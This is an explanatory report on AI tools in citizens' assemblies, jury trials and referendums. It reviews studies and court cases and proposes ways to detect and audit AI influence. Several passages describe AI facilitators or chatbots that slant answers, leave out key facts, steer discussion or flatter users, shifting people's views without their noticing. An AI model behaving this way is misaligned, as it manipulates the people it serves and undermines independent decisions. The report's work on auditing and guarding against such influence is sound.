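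*Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a pilot at an assembly on energy consumption in Finland in winter 2025. The organisers tested several uses of generative AI to help members produce a written statement, which is often slow in a large assembly. Such tools can help word questions for experts and then summarise, rank and edit the arguments. The team planned to evaluate the tools using surveys of members and facilitators and its own observations. The paper's published abstract gives no results.

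### What members lose when AI does the work

DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, worries that members' ability to deliberate may decline when these tools work smoothly. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), which it published in July 2026, compares the abilities deliberation requires to muscles that weaken without use. It lists seven: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability (including the willingness to share feelings and tolerate conflict), collaboration, imagination and facilitation.

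For each ability, Chwalisz and colleagues separate uses of AI that strengthen it from uses that replace it. Live translation lets people respond directly to one another, and automated note-taking lets facilitators pay more attention to the group. But a tool that writes a member's contribution replaces the member's own words, and a program that decides who speaks replaces the facilitator's judgement. Practitioners told the researchers that using a model to summarise a discussion and presenting the result to members as "what you said" puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions.

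Enríquez and colleagues accept part of this. They want AI to support active citizenship without replacing it, and to make information easier to reach without speeding up the thinking itself. They disagree with Chwalisz and colleagues mostly about summaries and moderation, which they count as support because people still reach the conclusions. Chwalisz and colleagues think that sorting out what the group has said is part of how members reach a shared judgement, so having AI do this for them can weaken the judgement.

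The muscle comparison is partly a hypothesis, but one experiment offers some support. In *Borrowed or kept?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 900 people to three groups and asked them to write an essay on a public policy question. One group had to submit a position and an outline before the AI became available, then compare its points with their own. Another used AI text with minimal changes, and the third had no AI. About 15 to 20 minutes later, everyone wrote a second essay without AI. Among the 659 people in the main analysis, those who had used AI text with minimal changes reasoned slightly worse (0.38 points on a seven-point scale) than those who had never had AI. Those who had submitted their own position and outline first did not reason worse than the group without AI.

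The effect was small, and the study did not test whether it lasts. The people who wrote first also did more work than those who adopted AI text, so the order of the steps may not explain the whole difference. But 20 minutes is long enough to matter to a panel, because members who let AI write their arguments might question the supplier's expert less well later the same morning.

Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues ran workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin in 2024 with "meaningful frictions", interruptions that encourage people to question the AI's output (*From Efficiency to Deliberation*, 2026). These interruptions make meetings longer and more expensive, so organisers lose some of the savings that attracted them to AI. If the county could afford only an AI-run panel or none, the AI-run panel might still be better, provided its members could really refuse. Replacing eight human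 facilitators whom the county could afford would be harder to defend.

### Whether people trust the result

Requiring consent is also supposed to give people a reason to accept decisions they dislike, and AI could undermine that. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 survey of 1,850 people chosen to represent Germany's adult population. Each read descriptions of six tasks in a public deliberation, three done by people and three by AI. Respondents were less willing to take part when AI did the task, and expected the deliberation to be worse. This negative effect was larger among those who saw more risks in AI and smaller among those who saw more benefits.

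News of an AI facilitator could bias a panel on AI software before it meets. Suppose half the county's residents are wary of AI, and 20 percent of them would approve the software, compared with 70 percent of the others, so that overall approval would be 45 percent. If the news made wary people only two-thirds as likely as others to accept an invitation, they would make up 40 percent of those who accepted, and approval among everyone who accepted would be 50 percent. Balancing the panel by age and education might not correct this, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that attitudes to AI do not follow the usual divides in political participation. The county could instead ask people about AI when it recruits them and balance the panel on their answers.

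People may mind AI less once they have used it. In an earlier study of the Stanford platform, participants rated automated discussions about as highly as those with human moderators. But good ratings do not prove that the AI had no effect on the result, as the charity experiment showed.

A few researchers have tried to use AI to strengthen what political scientists call "losers' consent", the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept a decision as legitimate. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built an AI interviewer that talked with people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work policies, such as the minimum wage. The system predicted how much each person would support a proposal and placed everyone on a chart. Users could open other people's profiles, hear recordings of their experiences, and correct the prediction about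 themselves.

In an experiment, all 181 participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had explored the chart considered the decisions more legitimate, trusted the process more and understood other people's views better. They were not consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed, perhaps because the chart also made divisions visible. The decisions had no real consequences, so the experiment cannot show how a family would react to losing its housing payment.

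The county could use a similar system to explain a decision to residents who were not on the panel. It would need to control carefully which profiles residents see, because the original system chose three for everyone to read. A sponsor that chose only profiles of sympathetic people who support its software could make an unfair decision feel fair.

### Four working rules

The evidence supports some fairly simple rules for a panel, although researchers have tested them only in part.

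Members at each of the county's eight tables should write down their decision, conditions and main reasons before anyone opens the software. Liu and colleagues tested how this order affects reasoning, but not whether it helps people resist a biased assistant. It probably gives only limited protection, since participants in many of the persuasion experiments stated their opinions before the conversation and still changed them. Naaman nevertheless writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, so that he knows the original idea was his. The panel can also compare the early notes with the AI's draft. If six tables wrote "only if an official reads each claim" and the AI's draft has "particular care" instead, someone is likely to notice.

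Members should be able to restore views that the AI leaves out of its draft. Any member could add a missing view without needing a majority, along with the number of members who share it. If the draft omitted that number, a determined member could make a view held by two people look as common as one held by 30. A human editor would then check the draft against the notes from every table. The Habermas Machine experiments tested part of this rule and found that criticism from members made the statements more popular and gave minorities more weight, but they did not test a right to restore a particular sentence.

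The organiser should keep a log of every prompt and output, including the AI facilitator's hidden instructions. Liu and colleagues' platform recorded the full text and time of each exchange, so this is practical. None of these experiments tested whether logging reduces a facilitator's slant or helps anyone detect it. Members may speak less freely about their own benefit claims if they expect strangers to read the record. The county could publish the instructions and drafts immediately but let only an independent reviewer see the conversations.

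The sponsor should not supply the tool. No experiment here compared a sponsor's facilitator with an independent one, so the case for this rule is indirect. Warnings did not protect people from a biased writing assistant, so telling members that the supplier owns the software would be a poor substitute for using an independent tool. An independent tool can also have a slant, so the supplier and the claimants' organisation should both be able to try it on sample discussions before the panel meets. If they cannot agree on a tool, members can write their conclusions on a flip chart instead.

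## Controlling what jurors, panel members and voters ask chatbots

Using an independent facilitation tool, or even a flip chart, doesn't stop members from asking chatbots on their own phones. Courts faced a similar problem when jurors began searching the web, and they have the strictest rule, which bars jurors from looking up anything about the case.

### Why jurors may use only what they hear in court

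The Ninth Circuit's *Conduct of the Jury*, a model instruction for civil trials in federal courts in the western United States, explains why jurors must not do their own research. Witnesses swear to tell the truth and the trial tests their accuracy, but nobody tests what a juror reads at home. Suppose a crash happened in the rain, and a juror asks a chatbot how far a car travels while braking from 50 miles an hour. If the answer assumes a dry road, no lawyer is there to object, as the other side's lawyer would if a witness made the same assumption.

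Jurors may still draw on what they already know. A mechanic can use her knowledge of brakes, and the other jurors can question her about it.

*A New Threat to a Fair Trial*, published by the National Law Review in June 2026, argues that chatbots threaten trials far more than web searches do. A juror who reads a Wikipedia article probably knows that nobody has vetted it for the case. A chatbot asked about negligence gives a confident, legal-sounding answer, with citations that may be invented or come from the wrong state's law. A juror can also describe the testimony to a chatbot and ask which witness is lying, a question no web page answers. The parties never see the reply, and another juror who asks the same question may get a different one. The difference between chatbots and web searches is shrinking, though, because search engines now put AI summaries above their results.

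### What judges tell jurors about AI

The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Conduct of jurors* (2025), an instruction for civil juries, bars jurors from using "artificial intelligence (AI), such as ChatGPT", search engines or social media to research any issue in the trial. The ban applies day and night until the judge discharges them. A committee proposed adding the reference to AI in March 2025, and the court's *Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Jury Instructions* (2025) drew no public comments. The court adopted the text on October 31, 2025, for all cases pending or filed on or after December 31.

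The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, as of August 2026, forbids "any research", including internet searches and dictionaries. The Third Circuit's *General Instructions for Civil Cases* (2026), used in federal courts in and around Pennsylvania, forbid using electronic tools to find information about the case "or to help you decide the case". Neither names AI, but a juror who asked ChatGPT about the defendant would break both rules. The Third Circuit's wording better covers a juror who pastes in her own notes and asks for a summary, which she may not think of as research.

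The Third Circuit's examples of smartphones still include BlackBerries, though it advises judges to add current technology. A good instruction would therefore describe the forbidden use and then give a short list of products, which judges can update. Nobody knows whether naming AI makes jurors more likely to obey the instruction.

Courts can also enforce the ban. California judges can warn jurors that they risk jail or a fine, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 101. Cautionary Admonitions* (2006). The Florida Supreme Court lets trial judges decide how and when to take away jurors' devices. England and Wales made research by jurors a crime in 2015, but jurors still search online, according to Yong's *At the Edge of Reason* (2026). Yong argues that punishment comes too late to protect the trial and wants judges to give plain-language directions in stages.

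### Two cases involving chatbots

On June 16, 2026, a Georgia judge was choosing a jury for the trial of Lacy Boles, who has pleaded not guilty to murdering her husband, when a clerk reported that a prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the answer with others who were waiting. The judge held that person in contempt, released the whole group and moved the trial to November, according to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026). The court lost only two days of jury selection because the trial had not begun, but the delay added five months to a case that dates from 2019.

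The other case is weaker evidence of a threat to verdicts. In a Florida lawsuit accusing Walmart, Walgreens and CVS of flooding counties with opioid prescriptions, one juror sent the judge a note complaining that another juror was bullying people and had grabbed and hugged her or him. The juror who complained had apparently used Google's Gemini to write the note, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge declares mistrial in opioid case with deadlocked, squabbling jury*. The judge dismissed the accused juror on a Friday. The following Monday, the 14th day of deliberations, the remaining jurors reported a deadlock and the judge declared a mistrial.

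The juror probably had to tell Gemini what had happened in a confidential jury room, and the accusation the judge then read may have owed some of its emphasis to Gemini. Nothing in that account suggests that the juror asked Gemini about the evidence, or that AI caused the deadlock.

### How courts decide whether a verdict stands

If a judge learns before the verdict that a juror has seen outside information, the jurors can still be questioned. *Jury Misconduct* (Farb and Tyner, 2017), a guide for North Carolina judges, lists the usual remedies, which are punishing the juror for contempt, telling the jury to disregard the information, substituting an alternate juror or declaring a mistrial. In a 2024 case, an appeals court approved a judge's decision to remove a juror for outside research and continue the trial after checking that the others could remain fair.

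After the verdict, jurors may testify about what outside information reached them but not about how it affected their votes. This rule protects the privacy of deliberations, and it means judges must estimate the information's effect on a hypothetical "average juror". In North Carolina, if the information violated the defendant's right to confront the evidence, the state must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it was harmless. The judge considers what the information was, how it reached the jury, how strong each side's case was, and whether the information was relevant to a disputed issue.

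In 2010, North Carolina's courts held that legal definitions a juror looked up on the internet were not "extraneous information", because the definitions did not concern the defendant or the case. Chatbots make that distinction harder to apply, because a juror who asks what "malice" means and mentions the testimony may get a definition already applied to the defendant.

US courts disagree about how much harm a defendant must show. In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court presumed that outside contact with jurors was harmful unless the government proved otherwise. Helgason explains in *Opening Pandora's Jury Box* that some appeals courts think later rulings removed this presumption.

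Courts also disagree about what counts as harm. In 2023 a jury convicted Erik Maund of conspiring to commit murder for hire. The binders it had taken into the jury room included evidence the judge had not admitted. The trial judge interviewed the jurors, found that they had considered this evidence, and ordered a new trial. In February 2026 an appeals court reversed that order because it thought the other evidence would have led to a conviction anyway. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Maund's lawyers, Hudson, Froehle and Thomas (2026), asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement. By their account, three federal appeals courts ask whether the information affected the jury's deliberations, and three others uphold the verdict if the result would have been the same without it.

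The second test avoids retrials that would probably end the same way. But it replaces the jury's assent with a judge's prediction of it, which defeats part of the purpose of asking a jury. The first test therefore suits a consent checkpoint better, at least when the body can meet again cheaply.

Verdicts often survive a juror's outside research. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a chiropractor's fraud convictions although a juror had done such research, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Musselman* (2026). A Michigan court also upheld convictions after a juror researched the timing of media coverage of an unrelated case. It found no "real and substantial possibility" that the research had affected the verdict, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*. As of June 2026, there was no known case of a court overturning a civil verdict because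 a juror used AI, according to the National Law Review.

All these tests require a court to know what the juror read. In 2023, the Court of Appeals of Mississippi ordered a trial court to question jurors and identify the specific material they had found online (Court of Appeals of Mississippi, 2025). A judge can often look up a web page again, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day, so the court would need the saved conversation.

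Phone records may not help either. In September 2026, lawyers for Lindsay Clancy, whose murder trial in Massachusetts had ended in a mistrial, asked a judge to investigate whether the lone juror who favoured conviction had used a phone during deliberations. They wanted records of calls and texts from 8 a.m. to 4:30 p.m. on each day of deliberations (Casey, 2026, *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror*). The case did not involve AI, and no court had found that the juror did anything wrong. Call and text records would not show what a juror had typed into a chatbot. Demanding chatbot logs as well would be a serious intrusion and might discourage jurors from holding out alone against the other 11.

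### Why a panel needs a different rule

The ban on outside research works for trial juries because two opposing sides have already searched for evidence and challenged each other's. The county's panel at first received only the supplier's briefing. Under the same ban, its members could not have discovered the missing error pattern. The grand jurors who refused to indict in 2025 and 2026 also knew things the prosecutor had not told them. A sponsor that controls the briefing would therefore have good reason to favour a strict ban.

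A ban would also be nearly impossible to enforce. Suppose the panel works for 60 days and each member has a 2 percent chance each day of asking a chatbot about the software. About 70 percent of the members, or 34 of the 48, would ask at least once. A ban would lower that number, but members who still asked would learn to hide what they had found out.

The county has four main options:

| Option | What it prevents or reveals | Main weakness |
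|---|---|---|
| Device-free sessions | Stops private look-ups during discussion | Does nothing about evenings at home |
| A shared, logged assistant | Lets everyone see and challenge the answers | One slant can reach the whole panel |
| Disclosure of private use | Brings outside claims into the open | Members may forget or conceal it |
| A balanced official tool for the public | Offers an alternative to commercial chatbots | People may not use it |

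Device-free sessions are cheap and make members listen to one another. Some members need a phone for translation or to reach a child's carer, so the organisers could lend them restricted devices. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 5021. Electronic Evidence* (2025) offers a model. It lets jurors use the court's equipment to view exhibits but not to go online. Even simple software can cause disputes. In January 2026 Miller, a New York judge, allowed a limited inspection of the technology a jury had used, after a convicted man objected to the program that played a recording.

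A shared assistant is useful only if its answers are public. Some federal judges already let jurors put questions to witnesses, and the Third Circuit's procedure would suit a chatbot. A juror writes down a question, and the judge discusses it with both sides' lawyers and puts it to the witness if the rules of evidence allow. The lawyers may then ask follow-up questions. The county could similarly post every question and answer, without the member's name, and give the supplier and the claimants' organisation a day to reply. If the assistant answered the question about delayed payments with "five working days", the claimants' organisation could point out that nobody had measured it.

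A panel member who has lived on housing benefit may not want the others to see a question that reveals this, so she may use her own chatbot instead. The organisers could let her ask the question privately, then publish a reworded version if she approves it.

The panel could adapt the Ninth Circuit's *Cautionary Instructions* (2020) to encourage disclosure. Under these instructions, the judge asks jurors each morning whether they have learned or shared anything about the case outside court, "even if it was accidental", and they may answer in private. The panel's facilitator could ask whether anyone had used a chatbot and what it had told them, with no penalty for saying yes. If a member's chatbot had confirmed the 97 percent figure, someone could trace the claim to the supplier's press release. If it had found a real problem that both briefings missed, the panel would benefit from hearing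 about it.

The county should probably combine device-free sessions, a public assistant independent of the supplier, and a daily question about private chatbot use. It should not ban research at home. A ban makes more sense for a panel that meets for one weekend, hears both sides and decides something about a particular person, because that is close to a trial.

### Voters and AI-made advertising

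Voters in a referendum may ask anyone anything, and a secret ballot prevents officials from checking what influenced them. Even modest use of a slanted chatbot could change a close result. If one voter in five consulted it and support among them rose by 5 percentage points, the overall yes vote would rise by 1 point, which would have been enough to reverse Switzerland's 2016 vote on the marriage penalty.

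An election office could offer a tool with prepared answers to a few hundred common questions. Each campaign would check the answers and add short replies, and the tool would refer voters with other questions to the source documents. This would be less convenient than a chatbot that writes a new answer each time, but officials could correct errors before the vote, and a court could later establish exactly what voters had read. Voters could still use commercial chatbots, so the tool's answers should be easy for those chatbots to find and quote.

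Advertising also reaches people who never ask a chatbot a question, and campaigns can use AI to make advertisements, including realistic videos of speeches that nobody gave. Labels would help voters recognise a fabricated speech, but they would not correct a misleading claim. Opponents can see a public advertisement and answer it, but nobody can answer a private chatbot conversation, so the prepared answers matter more for chatbots than for advertising.

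### Counting actual use

Half of Americans had used a chatbot by 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to the National Law Review. That figure does not measure how many used one to decide a verdict, a panel's recommendation or a vote. The court cases do not measure this either, because judges learn of a juror's chatbot use only when someone reports it or it leaves a visible trace.

An anonymous survey of jurors after their trials would be a good start. In California, at least, released jurors may discuss the case with anyone. The survey should have separate questions on whether jurors used a chatbot to look up a word, ask about the law, ask who should win or get help with writing, since these uses carry very different risks. It should also cover whether they told the other jurors about it.

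Jurors may not admit to using a chatbot against a judge's order, but a survey can protect them with a coin toss. Each juror tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the juror used a chatbot. If 60 percent answer "yes", about 50 points come from jurors who tossed heads and 10 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20 percent of all jurors used a chatbot. With 4,000 jurors, that estimate would be accurate to within about 3 points, provided they followed the instructions.

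Panel members, who would face no penalty, could keep a short daily diary of their chatbot use. For referendums, exit pollsters could ask voters whether they had consulted a chatbot about the measure and invite some to share the conversation. Volunteers would not be typical of all voters, but their conversations would show whether chatbots were giving people on both sides the same facts.

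## Checking whether a decision was independent

Surveys and diaries can show how many members used a chatbot, but not whether it changed their votes. If an auditor asked members whether it had, most would answer honestly, but many would be wrong, like the people who wrote essays with a biased assistant and did not notice that their views had shifted.

US courts rely on a similar question when they ask prospective jurors whether they can be impartial. The Civil Jury Project's *The Inability of Jurors to Self-Diagnose Bias* describes a test of this in a mock civil trial. Half the participants first read an inadmissible article that portrayed the defendant very negatively, and the rest read an irrelevant one. The researchers then asked participants whether they could be impartial and removed everyone who admitted bias. If people could detect their own bias, this should have removed the article's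 effect. The legal news site JD Supra reports that the screening did not work and was not necessarily better than no screening.

People's opinion of an AI also doesn't reliably show how much it affected them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them.

Questionnaires can also raise false alarms. Tully's *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* describes two citizens' juries in Manchester whose members reported each day whether anyone had tried to influence them. Most saw no bias, but one juror took differences in the quality of the witnesses' presentations for deliberate manipulation. Questionnaires are still useful for detecting influence that people notice, such as threats, offers of money or a facilitator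 who keeps cutting someone off.

### Private votes between sources

An auditor can learn more by comparing members' views just before and after each source. The county's panel could hold a secret vote after each step: reading the question, hearing the witnesses, reading each briefing, using the assistant and finishing the discussion.

Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, similarly tracked the views of the 47 members of three Scottish citizens' juries on wind farms. On a scale from −12 to 12, average support for wind power fell from 2.6 to −0.5 on the day the witnesses spoke. It barely changed during a break of two or three weeks, then fell to −1.3 on the day of deliberation. About four-fifths of the change came before the formal deliberation, so an auditor who polled members only on the last day would have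 missed it. An earlier Australian jury of 12 had shown the same pattern.

The timing of the polls can also mislead. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy by text in groups of three. Before the discussion, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons without arguing for a side. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. During that time, 30 percent of the chatbot group changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17 percent of the control group. But the control group moved more during the discussion, and the average total change was 0.73 points on a seven-point scale with the chatbot and 0.79 without it. A poll straight after the chatbot session would have suggested that AI was changing more minds,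 although its effect was mostly to make people change their minds earlier.

Li and colleagues found no sign that their chatbot systematically steered people, and the average direction of change was also similar across the groups. An auditor needs to check direction as well as size, because a slanted assistant could push everyone towards yes without making the total change unusually large.

The polls should be short, and nobody should see the totals before the final vote, because the supplier could use them to tailor its last presentation. The polls cannot show whether a change was justified.

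### Control groups and rival briefings

To find out what AI contributed, the auditor needs to know what would have happened without it. Some deliberative polls have used control groups to answer this kind of question. *America in One Room* brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a weekend of discussion in 2019, while a control group of 844 answered the same questionnaires at home. James Fishkin said the control group "didn't change appreciably at all on the issues" while the participants changed dramatically, according to Salon's *Civil discourse over "civil war"* (2019). *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, reports that the two groups also voted differently a year later.

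A control group that stays at home can show only whether the deliberation weekend as a whole changed participants' opinions. An Irish experiment in 2011 came closer to separating the effects of the weekend's parts by giving the control group the same information packs but no discussion. The control group's opinions changed less than the participants' did, so the packs alone did not explain the whole effect.

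To measure how AI affects a deliberation, an auditor needs a control group that goes through the same event without AI. For this group, people would write the briefing from the same documents, answer questions and moderate the table discussions. If the control group got no briefing, the auditor could not separate the effect of AI from the effect of being informed. The auditor should assign participants to groups by lottery, because people who volunteer for an event without AI may already distrust AI.

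This comparison would not reveal a slant that human and AI authors share. To detect one, the auditor can run two parallel panels, one using the supplier's briefing and the other using a briefing from the claimants' organisation. If both panels approve the software, the approval probably does not depend on who wrote the briefing. If they disagree, the auditor still has to consider how often two panels disagree by chance.

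### How much human-run panels vary

Tully's two 17-member juries both heard the same five witnesses on whether Britain's National Health Service should create linked patient records for research. One jury voted yes by 17 to 0 and the other by 13 to 4. If members voted independently, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The juries also voted, by 9 to 8 and 12 to 5, that patients should have a choice about their own records. Both votes would pass under a simple majority rule, but only the second would pass under a two-thirds rule.

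The form of the question also affected the answers. Four members of the second jury voted no when the only options were yes and no. In a questionnaire that offered several kinds of yes, none of the 34 jurors chose a plain no before or after the event.

The Scottish juries differed more. Average support for wind power ended at 2.3 in Aberfeldy, near a large wind farm; 0.9 in Coldstream, which had none; and −8.2 in Helensburgh, where a developer had proposed one. Most of the recruits who didn't turn up in Helensburgh mildly supported wind power, and the one strong supporter left on the jury felt like "the only one". If Helensburgh had been the only jury with an AI facilitator, an auditor might easily have blamed the AI for the result.

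Larger panels have produced more consistent results. Eight Texas electricity companies held deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998, each with about 175 to 250 customers. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports that in all eight polls, more people put energy efficiency first after the event than before it. The basic pattern held even when the speakers changed. The polls were not strict repetitions, because the questions sometimes differed and each company had its own advisory committee. But the results surprised the companies that paid for the polls, which is some evidence that the companies had not controlled the outcome.

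The same people can also be fairly consistent. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) changed participants' pseudonyms so that juries reconvened on similar cases without knowing they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals. The experiment gives little evidence of what a different jury would have decided, which an auditor of a sortition panel needs to know.

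### How many people a test needs

If support without a slant is *p* and support with it is *q*, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

The 7.85 comes from two common requirements, that the test have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and at most a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Detecting a rise from 60 to 70 percent takes 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 350 people per group.

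People who talk together tend to end up voting alike, so eight people at one table provide less information than eight strangers. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of people at each table and *r* is the correlation between their opinions. For tables of eight with a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7.

| Change in support | People per group, voting alone | People per group, after talking at tables of eight |
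|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | about 1,600 | about 2,700 |
| 60% to 70% | about 350 | about 600 |
| 50% to 71% | about 80 | about 140 |

The effect in the bottom row is the same size as that of the overt conversation about basic income. The effects in the other two rows match the rough estimate of 5 to 10 points for a slanted assistant that nobody contradicts.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. If it were 0.2, the middle row would need about 850 people per group. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) offers a way to measure persuasion within small groups, which could help auditors replace the assumption with evidence.

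One panel is therefore far too small to detect a slant reliably. If an auditor gave the AI to half of a 100-person panel and a human substitute to the other half, and members talked at tables of eight, the test would detect a rise from 60 to 70 percent about one time in eight. Even the experiment by Li and colleagues, with just under 400 people in each condition, would be slightly too small. A single jury has no comparison group, so its vote cannot reveal a slant.

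The county could instead test the assistant on about 1,200 other residents before the panel meets. Online trials make this affordable. Li and colleagues paid their 1,173 participants roughly $12,000 in total for half an hour each, although a realistic test of a benefits briefing would take longer.

Researchers could also combine results from many real panels. If each county panel had 48 members at tables of six, and half the tables used the AI, about 22 panels would be enough to detect the ten-point rise. Members would have to vote after their table's discussion but before the whole panel met, or the AI's influence could spread to the other tables. Few counties would hold 22 such panels, so a state office would need to collect the results. The office would learn the AI's average effect but could still miss one badly slanted briefing.

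Even if a trial with 600 people in each group found no difference, the true slant could be about 7 points, which is enough to change a close vote.

### Reading the logs

An auditor can learn more about a particular panel from the assistant's logs than from the panel's vote. If each of the county panel's 48 members asked the assistant ten questions, one auditor could read all 480 answers in a week at five minutes each. The auditor would look for claims the sources do not support and for important facts, such as the error pattern, that the assistant repeatedly left out.

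*New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists questions for auditing AI in several roles, including whether a moderator is harsher on certain ideas, whether a translator serves some groups of citizens worse, and whether a facilitator intervenes more on some ideas than others. An auditor needs examples from both sides to answer these questions. For instance, 12 interruptions of the software's critics might look suspicious to an auditor who doesn't know that the facilitator also interrupted its supporters 14 times.

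The auditor can also ask the same model the members' questions again, without the supplier's hidden instructions or with the rival briefing loaded. Readers who do not know which answers came from which version can then compare them. This works only if someone independent has kept the log, the instructions and a usable copy of the model, because the supplier may have updated the model since. Rerunning the questions can show that the assistant slanted its answers, but not that members believed them.

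### What a refusal rate shows

A consent checkpoint's refusal rate doesn't by itself show whether its decisions are independent. A panel that never refuses may have lost its independence, or sponsors may bring it only proposals they expect it to accept, as prosecutors may have done with federal grand juries. Frequent refusals could also reflect either bad proposals or members who refuse everything from a sponsor they dislike.

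Small samples also make this harder. If a county's panels approved all of their first 20 proposals, the underlying refusal rate could still be as high as 14 percent. To detect a fall in refusals from 20 to 10 percent after the county adopted AI briefings, an auditor would need about 200 proposals from before the change and 200 from after it.

Changes made to proposals before the vote can reveal a panel's influence. Suppose two counties each refuse 2 of 40 proposals. In the first, sponsors rewrote 15 of the 40 after panel members asked difficult questions, while in the second no sponsor changed anything. The first county's panels clearly have some influence that the refusal rate does not show. An auditor could also give a separate, paid test panel a proposal with a serious flaw and see whether its members find the flaw and refuse the proposal. Repeated failures to refuse such proposals would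 be better evidence of a problem than a low refusal rate.

### Remedies and who should order them

Before the vote, the organiser can usually correct a wrong figure, provided both sides see the correction and members have time to discuss it. A correction is less likely to work if the whole discussion was slanted. Palo Alto University summarises a 2017 experiment in which mock jurors biased by pretrial publicity passed their bias to jurors who had not seen the publicity. Replacing the few members who used a slanted chatbot may therefore not remove its influence on the rest.

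If an error found after the vote concerns one fact that members can reconsider separately, the same panel could vote again. If a facilitator or assistant steered much of the discussion, a fresh panel is safer. The Swiss court that annulled the marriage-penalty vote asked whether the error could have changed the result, and a panel's margin helps answer that. If the county's panel approved the software by 26 votes to 22, two members changing sides would remove the majority. At 33 to 15, nine would have to change sides. A ten-point slant would shift about five votes on average. The auditor should not rely on the margin alone, because a major omission might have moved far more people.

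Neither the sponsor nor the organiser whose mistake is in question should choose the remedy. An independent auditor could investigate and publish the findings, and a court or tribunal could then decide. Separating the two jobs gives both sides a chance to challenge the auditor's statistics before anyone cancels a vote.

The losing side will have a strong reason to look for faults. A rerun gives a supplier a second chance after a refusal, much as resubmitting the proposal would. A party could even plant an error in its own briefing and reveal it only if it lost. The rules should bar parties from relying on their own errors, or on errors they knew about but didn't disclose before the result, and should set a short deadline for challenges.

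Opponents can abuse challenges too. If the software stays off while a tribunal considers the case, each month of delay affects about 3,300 claims. The tribunal could reject weak challenges within days and make whoever brings a frivolous one pay its costs, up to a limit that a small organisation of claimants could afford.

### Certification and outside audit

Many counties could not run these tests themselves. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that public institutions often lack the staff to evaluate AI tools for deliberation, and routinely waive their audit rights or use them poorly. No established international certification standard exists for such tools. Weinberg wants bodies such as the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization to help set minimum requirements, as others have done for election technology.

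Weinberg proposes that independent testers check whether an AI summariser preserves dissenting and uncommon views about as well as human summarisers do, and that tools that fail not be used. This is much easier to test than influence on votes. If human summaries kept 80 percent of minority points and the AI kept 70 percent, testers could detect the difference by having people and the AI each summarise about 290 such points, without assembling a panel. Weinberg also wants participants to check AI summaries before decision-makers receive them, and to have a way to seek redress if a summary misrepresents them. Vendors would have to pass audits to renew their contracts.

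A certificate would cover a tool under test conditions, and the same tool could behave differently with the supplier's briefing and instructions. The certificate should expire when the developer changes the model, and the county should publish its settings so that anyone can compare them with the certified ones. Certification could also favour large companies that can afford the tests. Counties would then have fewer tools to choose from, and more panels would be exposed to the same slant.

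Outside review of the event itself can fill some of these gaps. In Tully's project, three people from national organisations reviewed the design, the choice of witnesses and the impartial witnesses' slides, and the organisers changed some of the materials as a result. But one of the reviewers and one of the witnesses came from the same body, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. The county could avoid such overlaps by having a state office assign auditors by lot from an approved list and pay them, regardless of their findings, from a fee on suppliers.
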